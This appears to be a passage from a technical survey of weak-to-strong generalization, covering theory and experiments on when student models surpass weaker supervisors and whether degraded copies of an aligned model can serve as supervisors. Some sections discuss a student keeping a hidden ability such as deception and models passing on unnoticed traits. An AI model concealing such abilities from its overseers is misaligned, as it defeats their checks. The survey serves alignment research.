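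This means that differences between the two models' features are an advantage, whereas in Xue and colleagues' formula a supervisor is better if it covers more of what the student can learn. The results differ because they concern different errors. Dong and colleagues assume that each model could represent the correct answer with an error much smaller than the noise. A supervisor that can't check facts violates this assumption, because its error is 0.59 even with unlimited correct grades. Under Dong and colleagues' bound for errors that don't come from noise, the student could inherit all of the supervisor's.

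In simulations with an overlap of 10, the student beat its supervisor. It also beat a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's n labels when n was moderate and there were enough weak labels. With an overlap of 90, the student beat its supervisor but not the strong model. With the noise variance reduced from 0.01 to 0.0004, about the size of the models' representation errors, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

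However, these simulations provide little evidence about missing features. Their settings imply that the correct answers have an average variance of only about 0.0003, compared with noise of 0.01 in the main tests. In the low-overlap case, the supervisor's features account for less than a fifth of that variance, but its representation error is still small, mainly because the correct answers vary so little. The researchers also tested the idea on a real task, estimating people's ages from photos, with one CLIP model as the student and five ResNet models as supervisors. They again report better recovery where the features differed more.

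### Labels that are barely better than guesses

A supervisor may also have the right feature but use it very little. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a yes-or-no task in which the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's. The correct answer depends on one direction that both models have, but that direction varies much more in the student's features. Both models have more features than training labels and fit their labels exactly.

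As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50 percent, while the student's can approach 100 percent, even though the student could represent the supervisor's function perfectly. The supervisor's labels agree with the truth slightly more often than chance, and the student's features amplify the direction responsible for that agreement. The rest of the supervisor's function is spread over so many ordinary directions that the student has too few labels to reconstruct it.

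Let λ be the strength of the correct direction in a model's output divided by the strength of everything else. The model's accuracy is then ½ + arctan(λ)/π. A λ of 0.05 gives 52 percent and a λ of 10 gives 97 percent.

The theorem describes how the quantities grow with n, the number of correct labels that the supervisor gets. The student has n^p features. It favours n^r directions, including the correct one, and these together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The supervisor's values are p_w, q_w and r_w, and the student trains on n^u weak labels. The supervisor fails if p_w + 1 < 2(q_w + r_w), and the student succeeds if

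u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

as long as there aren't too many weak labels. Below this threshold, the student also ends up guessing.

For example, if the student has p = 2, q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, and the supervisor has p_w = 1.8, q_w = 1 and r_w = 0.5, the theorem guarantees success for u between 1.1 and 1.3. For n = 1,000, that is about 2,000 to 8,000 weak labels. The student would have a million features, and its correct direction would have about 126 times the variance of an ordinary one. The supervisor would have about 250,000 features, and its correct direction would have 8 times the variance of an ordinary one. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the theorem holds in the limit of large n.

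The result requires the supervisor to have the correct direction among its features. Otherwise, its labels would be independent of the truth in this model, and no number of them would help. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once weak labels far outnumber the student's features, and sooner if the supervisor relies on a wrong direction that is also fairly prominent in the student's features. Zeinalpour and Najafi found a related limit for students with more random features than their supervisor. How much error such a student filters out depends on the number of weak labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller.

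### Patterns that occur together

A supervisor can sometimes teach a pattern it can't use at all, if the pattern occurs alongside one it can use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves this for a linear image classifier that supervises a nonlinear one. Each image contains two patterns and noise. Some images have only easy patterns, some have only hard ones, and some have one of each.

A hard pattern indicates the same answer when its light and dark areas are swapped. A linear supervisor can't use it, because any weight that helps with one version hurts equally with the other. The supervisor's accuracy is exactly 50 percent on images with only hard patterns. The student can use separate filters for the two versions.

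The student learns the hard patterns from images that contain both easy and hard patterns, as in the overlap theory of Shin and colleagues. The proof requires that these images be common enough relative to images with only hard patterns, and that the easy patterns be easier for both the supervisor and the student to learn.

In a simulation, 40 percent of images had only easy patterns, 30 percent had only hard ones and 30 percent had both. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1 percent, about what one would expect if it guessed on the hard-only images. The student's result depended on the number of weak labels:

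- With 75 labels, the student memorised them and did about as well as its supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, it also memorised them but ended up more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it became nearly perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels.

The last case is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result. Their student needs many labels and can fit them all, but it succeeds only while it has too few to reconstruct the supervisor's function. With 20,000 labels, the wrong ones on hard-only images consistently indicate that the hard patterns are irrelevant to the label, and long training teaches the student to ignore those patterns.

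Something similar happens in the essay example if good writing and accurate facts tend to occur together. Early in training, x2 gains some weight because it is correlated with the labels. With enough labels, further training returns that weight to zero, because x1 accounts for the whole correlation. Co-occurrence can therefore restore a missing feature, but training to convergence may remove it.

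The pattern was weaker in a test on real images. The researchers used pairs of handwritten digits, both odd or both even, and dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard. The models had to classify each pair as odd or even. With 500 weak labels, the student was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The students' accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the decline from 2.4 to 0.7 points is uncertain.

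### When a missing feature helps

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, show that a student can do better when trained by a supervisor that lacks certain features than when trained on correct labels. In their model, the student has more features than training labels, and it fits the labels exactly with the smallest weights that can do so. The supervisor has the correct weight for every feature it uses, but it leaves some features out.

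With so few labels, the student learns the weights of high-variance features well and those of low-variance features badly. Let ζ be the fraction of a feature's weight that the student fails to learn, and let Ω, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly unexplained variation in the labels disturbs the student's other weights. Keeping a feature in the labels adds ζ²/(1 − Ω) times as much error as dropping it, so the supervisor should drop every feature for which ζ² > 1 − Ω.

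Suppose Ω is 0.5. If the student would miss half of a feature's weight, the penalty for keeping the feature is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the supervisor should keep it. If the student would miss 90 percent, the penalty is 0.81/0.5 = 1.62. The student would then learn almost nothing about the feature, and the feature's influence on the labels would act as noise.

If the variance of the i-th strongest feature is 1/i², Ω is about 0.5 and the ideal supervisor keeps roughly as many features as the student has labels. A supervisor that could also change its weights should increase them for the features that the student learns well, to compensate for the student's tendency to learn small weights. If the student learns 90 percent of a feature, the ideal increase is about 10 percent.

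In the essay example, by contrast, the missing feature raised the student's error by 0.36, because that student had unlimited labels and would have learned x2 perfectly from correct grades. Ildiz and colleagues prove that no supervisor can beat correct labels when the student has more labels than features. Even when a supervisor does beat them, the student's error doesn't fall any faster as labels are added. In one of their examples, halving the error takes four times as many labels, whether the labels come from the ideal supervisor or are correct.

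Real weak models don't lack features in the way the theory requires. When the researchers used three small image classifiers to supervise a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the student beat every supervisor but never matched the same model trained on correct labels. They attribute this shortfall to the supervisors' failure to select features as the theory assumes.

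## Is an underfitted supervisor better than an overfitted one?

A model *underfits* when it has too little capacity or training to learn a real pattern. Its mistakes are systematic, so a similar model trained on other data would repeat them. A model *overfits* when it learns noise in its training data as if it were signal, so it would make different mistakes if trained on other data. A supervisor that lacks a feature is an extreme case of underfitting, but a supervisor can also have every feature it needs and weight them wrongly.

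### Two supervisors with opposite mistakes

Suppose the correct score for a response is its quality, x, and that x and all the other features are independent standard normal variables. An underfitted supervisor that gives a score of 0.8x has a mean squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. An overfitted supervisor gives x the correct weight but also gives weight to ten irrelevant features, such as the number of commas. If each of those weights squared is 0.02, its mean squared error is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

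| Supervisor | What the student does | Student's error | How often it picks the better of two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitted | Copies the supervisor | 0.04 | 100% |
| Underfitted | Shrinks the weight by 0.8 again | 0.1296 | 100% |
| Overfitted | Copies the supervisor | 0.20 | 87% |
| Overfitted | Halves only the irrelevant weights | 0.05 | 93% |
| Overfitted | Shrinks every weight by 0.83 | 0.167 | 87% |

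The student can achieve a lower squared error than the overfitted supervisor but not than the underfitted one, because the labels don't show that 0.8 should have been 1. The last column, however, shows that the underfitted supervisor makes perfect choices, because shrinking every weight equally doesn't change the ranking of responses. For the same reason, shrinking all the overfitted supervisor's weights equally reduces the squared error without improving any choices. To choose better, the student must shrink the irrelevant weights more than the relevant one.

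Underfitting can change rankings when it is uneven. Suppose the correct score is helpfulness plus safety, and the supervisor has learned 90 percent of the weight on helpfulness but only 40 percent of the weight on safety. Response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and response B scores 1 and 2.5. B is better, by 3.5 to 3, but the supervisor prefers A, by 2.7 to 1.9.

### Making up for too little regularisation

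*Regularisation* is any restraint on training that favours simpler functions. Ridge regression, one form of it, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Moniri and Hassani analysed a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression. The supervisor's best penalty is the variance of the label noise times the number of features per correct label. If the supervisor's penalty is at least that large, the student can't achieve a lower error than the supervisor, whatever penalty the student uses. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, the student can often make up for part of the shortfall.

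For example, suppose there are 500 features, 2,000 correct labels with a noise variance of 1, and true weights whose squares add up to 1. Moniri and Hassani's formulas give an error of 0.333 for a supervisor with no penalty. A student that trains on 2,000 of the supervisor's labels with a penalty of about 0.24 has an error of 0.263. The supervisor would have had an error of 0.236 with the best penalty, 0.25, so tuning the supervisor is better than relying on the student to correct its errors.

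This gain also doesn't improve rankings. The ridge penalty is the same in every direction, so it brings the weights closer to the right size without bringing their direction closer to that of the true weights. Moniri and Hassani therefore studied a second student, which penalises one direction, representing something learned in pretraining, much less than the others. When this direction correlated strongly enough with the true weights, the student could beat even a supervisor with the best penalty, as well as some with too large a penalty. When the correlation was weak, it could not beat the supervisor with the best penalty.

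A related question is whether the student's error also falls faster as the supervisor gets more correct labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, found that the answer depends on the supervisor's main source of error:

- If label noise dominates, the student can always improve the rate with a suitable size and penalty.
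- If systematic error dominates, the student can improve the rate only under narrow conditions, and it must be wider than its supervisor.
- If the supervisor already has the best size and penalty, no student can improve the rate.

In the first case, the student can improve greatly on its supervisor. In one setting covered by the theory, a well-tuned model with 1,000 correct labels fits about 10 directions, so its error from noise is about 10/1,000 = 0.01. An overfitted supervisor fits about 1,000 directions, so its error from noise is about 1, and more labels don't reduce it. A student trained only on this supervisor's labels can still reach the well-tuned model's rate, with error falling by a factor of 100 when the number of labels grows by a factor of 1,000.

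To do so, the student has to fit fewer directions than its supervisor, and with unlimited weak labels it also has to be the narrower network. The "strong" student in this setting is therefore the more constrained model, which isn't what people usually mean by a more capable one.

### Why a small network can still help

In the second case in that list, a student can sometimes, surprisingly, correct a systematic error. When it can, the dominant error comes from the supervisor's small number of random features. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this error on its own in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. Their supervisor has unlimited correct labels and the best possible last layer, so its only weakness is having few features. The student has the same design but far more features.

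Each random feature mixes some directions that are relevant to the target with many that are irrelevant. A small network has too few features to cancel the irrelevant parts. If the target has variance 1 and the supervisor's error is L, least squares makes the supervisor's output (1 − L) times the target plus an unrelated remainder with variance L(1 − L). With L = 0.2, the output is 0.8 times the target plus a remainder with variance 0.16. The supervisor therefore makes both mistakes from the table, with shrinkage contributing 0.04 to its error and irrelevant directions contributing 0.16. A student that dropped only the remainder would have an error of 0.04, the square of the supervisor's error.

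Early stopping can do this because gradient descent learns some directions sooner than others. In this model, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the supervisor's weight on a direction by time t, where λ is larger for directions in which the student's features vary more. Suppose λ is 1 for the target and 0.01 for the directions in the remainder:

| Training time | Share learned, target direction | Share learned, irrelevant directions | Student's error |
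|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.244 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.043 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.065 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.198 |

A student that stops at time 1 does worse than its supervisor, and one that continues to time 500 has copied nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes. A wide range of stopping times between these two works well. If the target were in the slow directions and the mistakes in the fast ones, early stopping would remove the target instead of the mistakes.

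Medvedev and colleagues prove that in linear networks, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's error. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they prove an exponent of at least 1.49 instead of 2, using a common approximation for random features. In simulations, supervisors with 16 to 256 units trained a student with 16,384 units. When training stopped at the best time for each supervisor, the student's error was about 1.18 times the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.85.

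They also prove that the student can't do much better than the square. With any stopping time, its error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

The limit is 0.034 for a supervisor with an error of 0.2 and 0.65 for one with an error of 0.9, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. In a chain of students, each training the next, every student's error is still at least ¼L².

This limit is on squared error, while Wu and Sahai measure accuracy, so it doesn't contradict their result that a supervisor barely better than chance trains a nearly perfect student. A supervisor with L = 0.9 outputs 0.1 times the target plus a remainder with variance 0.09. If the target and the remainder are both normally distributed, the supervisor picks the better of two responses 60 percent of the time. A student that dropped the whole remainder would always pick the better one, but its squared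 error would fall only from 0.9 to 0.81. A very underfitted supervisor may therefore be good enough to train a student to choose between responses, but not to predict the target's value.

### When the student reaches the quadratic limit

Oliveira and Paquette worked out which targets and stopping times allow the full quadratic improvement. They sort patterns by degree, a measure of complexity similar to the degree of a polynomial. A degree-2 pattern can depend on products of two inputs, and a degree-4 pattern on products of four. The student learns low degrees first. Wider supervisors can represent higher degrees, and a supervisor's mistakes are concentrated near the highest degree it can represent.

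Suppose there are 10 inputs, the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has 10⁵ units, which puts the limit of its capacity at degree 5. The theory is for very large numbers of inputs and ignores constant factors, so these errors only illustrate the pattern:

- The supervisor's error is about 10⁻³.
- A student that stops after learning degree 2 has an error of about 10⁻⁶, the square of the supervisor's.
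- A student that continues through degree 4 has an error of about 10⁻⁵, because it has begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes.
- A student that continues through degree 6 is back at about 10⁻³.

Targets that mix degrees can rule out the quadratic improvement. Suppose 10⁻⁵ of the target's variance has degree 4 and the rest has degree 2. If the student stops early, it misses the degree-4 part and has an error of about 10⁻⁵. If it trains long enough to learn that part, it also copies the supervisor's degree-4 mistakes, which are about the same size. Its lowest possible error is therefore about 10⁻⁵, although a student could reach the quadratic improvement on either part alone.

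The result is worse if part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity. With 10³ units, the supervisor can't learn degree 4. If the degree-4 part makes up a tenth of the target's variance, the supervisor and the student both have errors of around 0.1, and no stopping time improves on this by more than a constant factor. If the supervisor can learn every part of the target, the stopping time doesn't have to be exact. Stopping at any point after the supervisor has learned the target's highest degree and before it reaches the limit of its capacity gives an improvement that grows with the number of inputs.

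### Scarce labels or features instead of early stopping

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear regression, a shortage of weak labels acts like early stopping. When there are only m weak labels and more than m features, a student that fits its labels exactly keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in an m-dimensional subspace. On average, it keeps a larger share of the weight on high-variance features than on low-variance ones, so it can retain more of the signal than of the noise.

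In one simulation with 400 features, the supervisor had 200 noisy labels, and the student did better than the supervisor once the student had about 17 weak labels. With more label noise and a steeper drop in variance from one feature to the next, the student did better than the supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

Their second model has an underfitted supervisor and no label noise. In one example, the target depends on 20 of 400 input directions, but the supervisor has only 16 random features, while the student has 320. According to their formulas, the student beats the supervisor with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, does worse with 144 to 648, and beats it again with 649 or more. The range where it does worse includes the point where the student has about as many labels as features, which makes its fit very unstable. Beyond that point, the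 student's width limits what it can copy, so extra labels only make its estimates more precise.

In this model, the student can outperform its supervisor only if it has more features than the supervisor and enough labels and features to capture the target.

### How long should the student train?

Stopping the student's training early helps if the supervisor's mistakes are mostly noise or lie in directions that the student learns late. If the supervisor has mainly given the right features too little weight, stopping early shrinks those weights further. Developers therefore need some idea of which kind of mistake the supervisor makes.

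One way to find out is to train several supervisors on separate data. Xu and colleagues did this with five supervisor–student pairs, each using its own 10,000 Amazon reviews, and split the cross-entropy loss into variance and squared bias. The variance is the average KL divergence of the individual models from their combined prediction, and the squared bias is the divergence of that combined prediction from the truth. Only measuring the bias requires correct labels beyond those used to train the supervisors.

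Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how longer training affects language models. The models had to identify which of two responses people had judged more harmless, and each stage used 4,000 examples. GPT-2-Base, the smallest GPT-2 model, supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Pythia-70M supervised three larger Pythia models. The students became less accurate with more passes through the weak labels, and GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95 percent.

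An exact copy would have performed as well as the supervisor, so GPT-2-XL must have learned something worse. With only 4,000 labels, it could fit the supervisor's answers on the training examples without learning how the supervisor would answer new ones, and its extra capacity gave it more ways to do this.

Yao and colleagues also measured *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Underfitting can worsen calibration without changing which answers the supervisor prefers. For example, if a supervisor multiplies the log-odds of a correctly calibrated prediction by 0.8, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.85. A student that trains on these probabilities learns to be underconfident. An overfitted supervisor tends to make the student overconfident.

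They prove that the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

2√(1 − e^(−D))

where D is the KL divergence between their predictions. This measure adds up the errors for all possible answers, so with two answers it is twice the usual *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If D is 0.01, the expected calibration errors can differ by up to about 0.10. The two smallest models had errors of only 0.042 and 0.049 when trained on correct labels, so the bound is too loose to guarantee good calibration unless the student matches its supervisor almost exactly.

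In the experiments, more capable supervisors produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisors grew. The best supervisor for accuracy was therefore not always the best for calibration. As training continued, the students became more like their small, well-calibrated supervisors, and their calibration improved while their accuracy declined. A developer who used calibration to decide when to stop would have trained them for too long.

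## Can a weak supervisor be made from an aligned strong model?

Whether a student filters out its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistakes, and developers rarely know what kind a person or a separately trained model makes. They would know more if they made the supervisor themselves, by taking a strong model that already behaves well and damaging it in a chosen way to produce a *degraded copy*. They could delete some of the model's features, prune it (set many of its weights to zero), add noise to the weights, or go back to a *checkpoint*, a snapshot saved earlier in training.

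There is very little direct evidence on whether a weak supervisor can be made from an aligned strong model. The closest experiments each test only part of the idea. Some remove an ability from a model but train a student of the same size, and others pass on a fondness for bears or skill at chess instead of alignment.

### A test bed, and why it is circular

Suppose developers have a strong model, M, and are confident that it behaves well. They could use it to test weak-to-strong supervision in four steps:

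1. Treat M's behaviour as the correct answer for every input.
2. Make a copy of M that lacks something specific, such as the ability to check facts.
3. Let the copy label data, and train M's original base model on those labels.
4. Compare the student with M, both overall and on inputs where the missing ability matters.

The student has to be the base model because the aligned model, M, already behaves as wanted. The standard weak-to-strong experiment needs tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or chess puzzles. In this version, M can supply a reference answer to any request, including one where tone or honesty matters. The developers also know what they removed from M to make the weak supervisor.

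However, the base model has nearly the same features as the degraded copy, so it can easily reproduce the copy's mistakes, as in Burns and colleagues' test with supervisors built from the student's own features. A test with degraded copies may therefore be harsher than one with a small, separately trained supervisor. It could also be more realistic if future models are good at predicting human mistakes.

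The idea is circular, because developers need an aligned strong model, M, before they can make degraded copies of it. Those copies can't help align the first model whose behaviour is too complicated for people to check. If M only appears to behave well, students will get credit on the test for reproducing M's hidden faults.

Developers who have M would also usually do better to train other models on M's own answers. An exception is when the student has few labels, as in the analysis by Ildiz and colleagues. Their supervisor is the true function with some features removed, which makes their theory the closest to modeling a degraded copy.

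### Removing an ability

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) examined what a student learns from a supervisor that lacks a particular ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (word fragments) each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model then supervised two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights. Both students learned to match the supervisor's output probabilities on text in both languages.

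Both students came to match the supervisor almost perfectly, but they differed when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with a supervisor that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

This suggests that a strong student stops using an ability its supervisor lacks but doesn't lose it, and a little further training brings it back. That is useful if the copy can't check facts, since a few correct labels might restore that ability in the student. But it is a problem if the student starts out with an unwanted ability, such as skill at deception, because training on an honest copy's answers may only hide it.

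Lee and colleagues also made real degraded copies by applying three "unlearning" methods to models that had both abilities. These methods also damage abilities they don't target. After one method suppressed multiplication and division, the model still got 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems right, but after another it got only 62 percent. So developers who tried to remove one feature from M would have to check what else they had damaged.

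### Undertrained copies

An early checkpoint of M is already weaker, so developers don't have to damage it artificially. But alignment training normally comes after pretraining, so a checkpoint from pretraining would not be aligned. Developers would have to align it separately or use one from partway through M's alignment training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a similar experiment with a harmless preference. They fine-tuned checkpoints of small Pythia models on documents saying that bears are people's favourite animal. Each fine-tuned model then supervised a student. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the supervisor's. The researchers removed text about bears from this training, but the students still acquired the preference, an effect known as *subliminal learning*.

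A supervisor from step 2,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps passed the preference to students from step 8,000 onwards in all 33 sets of checkpoint pairs tested. Supervisors from step 8,000 onwards passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000, and supervisors from step 1,000 passed on almost nothing. A very undertrained model can therefore teach a simple preference, as long as the student is developed enough to pick it up. The fully pretrained 160-million-parameter model also passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters.

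Early checkpoints were worse supervisors when the students saw only their output, which was lists of numbers, and not their probabilities. The supervisors had an almost perfect preference for the chosen animal from early in pretraining, but only those from late checkpoints passed much of it to the students. The two experiments also differed in how the supervisors acquired the preference, so the missing probabilities may not be the only reason for the worse results.

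A single checkpoint may also lack something that other checkpoints have. In an experiment in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), a student reached full accuracy by learning from two intermediate checkpoints and then the finished model. Both checkpoints had to come from the period when the supervisor was improving abruptly. One intermediate checkpoint was not enough, because different features became prominent at different steps.

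### Matching the damage to real mistakes

A test with degraded copies is informative only if the copies make mistakes like those of real supervisors. Research on image generation shows how much the kind of degradation can matter. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) improved an image model by comparing its output at each step with a worse version's output and moving it further from the worse one. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

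| Guiding model | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 2.56 |
| Same size, less training | 1.51 |
| Smaller, full training | 2.13 |
| Smaller, less training | 1.34 |

This works because a smaller or less trained model tends to make the same mistakes as the main model, only larger. The researchers confirmed this by deliberately damaging both models. With 5 percent dropout, which switches off random units, the main model's FID rose to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10 percent dropout brought the FID back to 2.55, about as good as the undamaged model. Adding different amounts of noise to the two models' inputs gave a similar result. But when one model had dropout and the other had noise, guidance didn't help.

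Guidance also failed when the researchers made the guiding model by damaging the main model with dropout or added noise. This damage causes different mistakes from those a normal model makes, so comparing the two models gave the wrong direction for guidance. By analogy, pruning M or adding noise to it may produce a supervisor that is about as inaccurate as a person but makes quite different mistakes.

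The analogy is limited because guidance steers away from what the guiding model does, whereas a student copies its supervisor's labels. Mistakes that the two models share help guidance, but they are also the mistakes a student is most likely to inherit in training. The image results are therefore a reason to choose the damage carefully, but they don't show that a well-matched copy would train a better student.

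### The convex hull of several copies

A real supervisor may have several weaknesses at once, each to some degree. Developers could therefore make copies with different weaknesses and train a separate student on each copy. The convex hull of the copies contains every supervisor whose answers are a weighted average of the copies' answers.

For some students, the results for the copies limit how badly any other supervisor in the hull can do. Li and Cai study *linear learners*, for which training on averaged labels gives the same student as averaging the students trained on each set of labels. One example is a last layer trained on fixed features with the same ridge penalty for all labels. The bound below follows from this property but is not one of their theorems.

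Let s1, …, sm be the students trained on the m copies. Suppose a real supervisor's answers are a weighted average of the copies' answers, with nonnegative weights w1, …, wm that add up to one.

1. By linearity, the student trained on the real supervisor is w1·s1 + … + wm·sm.
2. Squared error is convex, so the error of averaged predictions is at most the average of their errors.
3. Therefore

student's error ≤ w1·error(s1) + … + wm·error(sm)

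The right-hand side can't exceed the largest error among the copies' students. Developers who measured all of these students' errors would have a limit that holds for every supervisor in the hull, even without knowing the weights. The limit also accounts for filtering, because it uses the students' errors rather than the copies' own errors.

For example, suppose the correct grade for the essays is again 0.8 x1 + 0.6 x2, where x1 represents the writing and x2 the facts, and both are normally distributed. Each of two copies lacks one of these features. The student has both, and enough labels to match its supervisor exactly.

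| Supervisor | Student's grades | Student's error | How often it picks the better of two essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without x2 | 0.8 x1 | 0.36 | 80% |
| Copy without x1 | 0.6 x2 | 0.64 | 70% |
| Equal mixture of the copies | 0.4 x1 + 0.3 x2 | 0.25 | 100% |

The bound for the equal mixture is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.5, twice the actual error. The bound is loose because the two copies make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If both copies lacked x2, every mixture would have an error of 0.36, equal to the bound.

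The correct grades are outside this hull. A mixture can give more weight to one feature only by giving less to the other, and the best mixture, with 64 percent of the weight on the copy without x2, has an error of 0.23. More labels can't reduce this error, just as they can't remove the error of plain fine-tuning in the 2025 analysis by Somerstep and colleagues, which also mixes two biased sources. The equal mixture still ranks every essay correctly because its grades are exactly half the correct ones.

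Adding the two copies' grades, instead of averaging them, gives exactly the correct grade. Li and Cai prove a more general result for supervisors whose answers are derived from the truth by known linear rules, such as deleting a feature. Together, the supervisors' answers determine everything about the truth except the part that all the rules remove. Developers know these rules for their own copies, but nobody knows what rules relate a person's answers to the truth.

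Charikar and colleagues asked whether a student with several supervisors could gain nearly the sum of its misfits with each of them. Averaging the supervisors' labels doesn't achieve this when the student's training is a projection. Li and Cai show that the student's gain over the averaged labels is then always largest when one supervisor gets all the weight. Averaging can still be better than using a single supervisor, because it can remove mistakes from the labels before the student sees them.

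### When the bound fails

Real supervisors may make mistakes that none of the copies make. Suppose a person's grades are 0.4 x1 + 0.3 x2 + 0.7 z, where z measures how much an essay flatters the reader and is independent of the other features. M ignores flattery, so no copy made by deleting features from M's formula can reward it, and the person is outside the hull. If the student has a feature for flattery, its error is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, which is worse than with either copy. Without that feature, its error stays at 0.25.

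Developers could look for such mistakes by finding the mixture of copies that best fits a person's labels and examining what it leaves unexplained. This would show only the mistakes that appear on the labelled inputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning isn't linear either, because it changes the student's features as well as the weights on them. Li and Cai note that adjusting the training settings for each set of labels also breaks linearity. The bound still holds when a linear learner starts from a pretrained last layer, because this adds the same offset to every student and the weights used to combine the students add up to one.

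The failure could be serious in a language model. If fine-tuning makes the student adopt one of several existing personas, labels halfway between two copies' labels might lead it to a third persona that is worse than the one either copy's labels would produce. Developers could check for this by comparing a student trained on averaged labels with the average of separately trained students. Until someone runs that comparison on a fully fine-tuned network, the bound remains a hypothesis for such networks.

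### From one generation to the next

Developers could also use M as the weak supervisor for its more capable successor, and rehearse this with a degraded copy of M. If the copy can train M's base model to behave like M, M might be able to train its successor. Using each model to supervise the next would partly answer the circularity objection, because the chain could begin with a model simple enough for people to check. But the rehearsal is an imperfect test, because the copy only lacks abilities that M has, while the successor may have abilities, and ways to misbehave, that M never had.

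The process resembles Burns and colleagues' bootstrapping, and the best recent evidence is again about skill. Uzunoğlu and colleagues began with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor on chess puzzles and used each trained student to supervise the next larger one. These are the accuracies of the final student, Qwen3-14B:

| Supervision | Random weak labels | Labels chosen by a trust function |
|---|---|---|
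| Directly from the 0.6B model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Directly from the 8B model | – | 46.1% |
| Through the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain helped much more when a trust function chose the labels, and it also beat direct supervision by the 8B model. But training a trust function requires correct answers, which are easy to get for chess puzzles and much harder for questions about whether a powerful model is behaving well.

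Whether alignment would last through many generations depends on how often each student corrects its supervisor's failures. Suppose that each new model behaves well in 95 percent of the cases where its supervisor did. If the first model is perfect and students never correct failures, the model ten generations later will behave well in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of cases. If each student corrects half of its supervisor's failures, the share settles at about 91 percent.

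Some methods limit how much the older model has to teach. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) uses a weaker model to help train an image model only until the student reaches the weaker model's level. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses two versions of a small image or video model, from before and after alignment training, to steer larger related models during generation without changing their weights. The goal is better-looking images that follow the prompt, which is far easier to check than honesty.

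An older model may also pass on unintended traits. When Pythia supervisors that preferred a particular animal taught students through lists of numbers, the preference passed most strongly to students built from the same base model. In the runs where a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, the median increase in the probability it gave the chosen animal was 35 percentage points when the two models shared a base model and 2 points when they differed in size. A degraded copy that supervises its own base model is therefore in the position where such traits pass most easily, at least when the student sees only the supervisor's output. When students learned from the supervisors' probabilities, the preference did not consistently pass more strongly between models with the same base.

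Testing the supervisor may not reveal these traits. Tang and colleagues made two kinds of supervisor with about the same preference for bears, one from documents that stated the preference at the start and the other from documents that stated it at the end. The first kind passed on much less of the preference, although the supervisors' own answers about animals barely showed this difference.

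## Can a weak model give a useful signal without giving good answers?

Most of the methods so far train the student on a weak supervisor's answers, so the student has to filter out whatever the supervisor gets wrong. Developers can instead compare two weak models and train the student on the difference between them. This can work even if both models give poor answers, because mistakes they share cancel out. Karras and colleagues used a similar comparison to steer an image model away from a worse version of itself.

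The usual pair is a small model before and after training on some task. For each possible answer a, the student's new target is:

log target(a) = log student(a) + α · [log tuned(a) − log untuned(a)] + constant

The multiplier α sets the strength of the change, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice, a is the next token.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one. The small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 before training and 0.4 afterwards, and the student starts at 0.6. Training moves the small model's odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a sixfold increase. With α = 1, the target multiplies the student's odds of 3:2 by six, which gives 9:1, or a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.79. The small model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability after training, so a student that copied it would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

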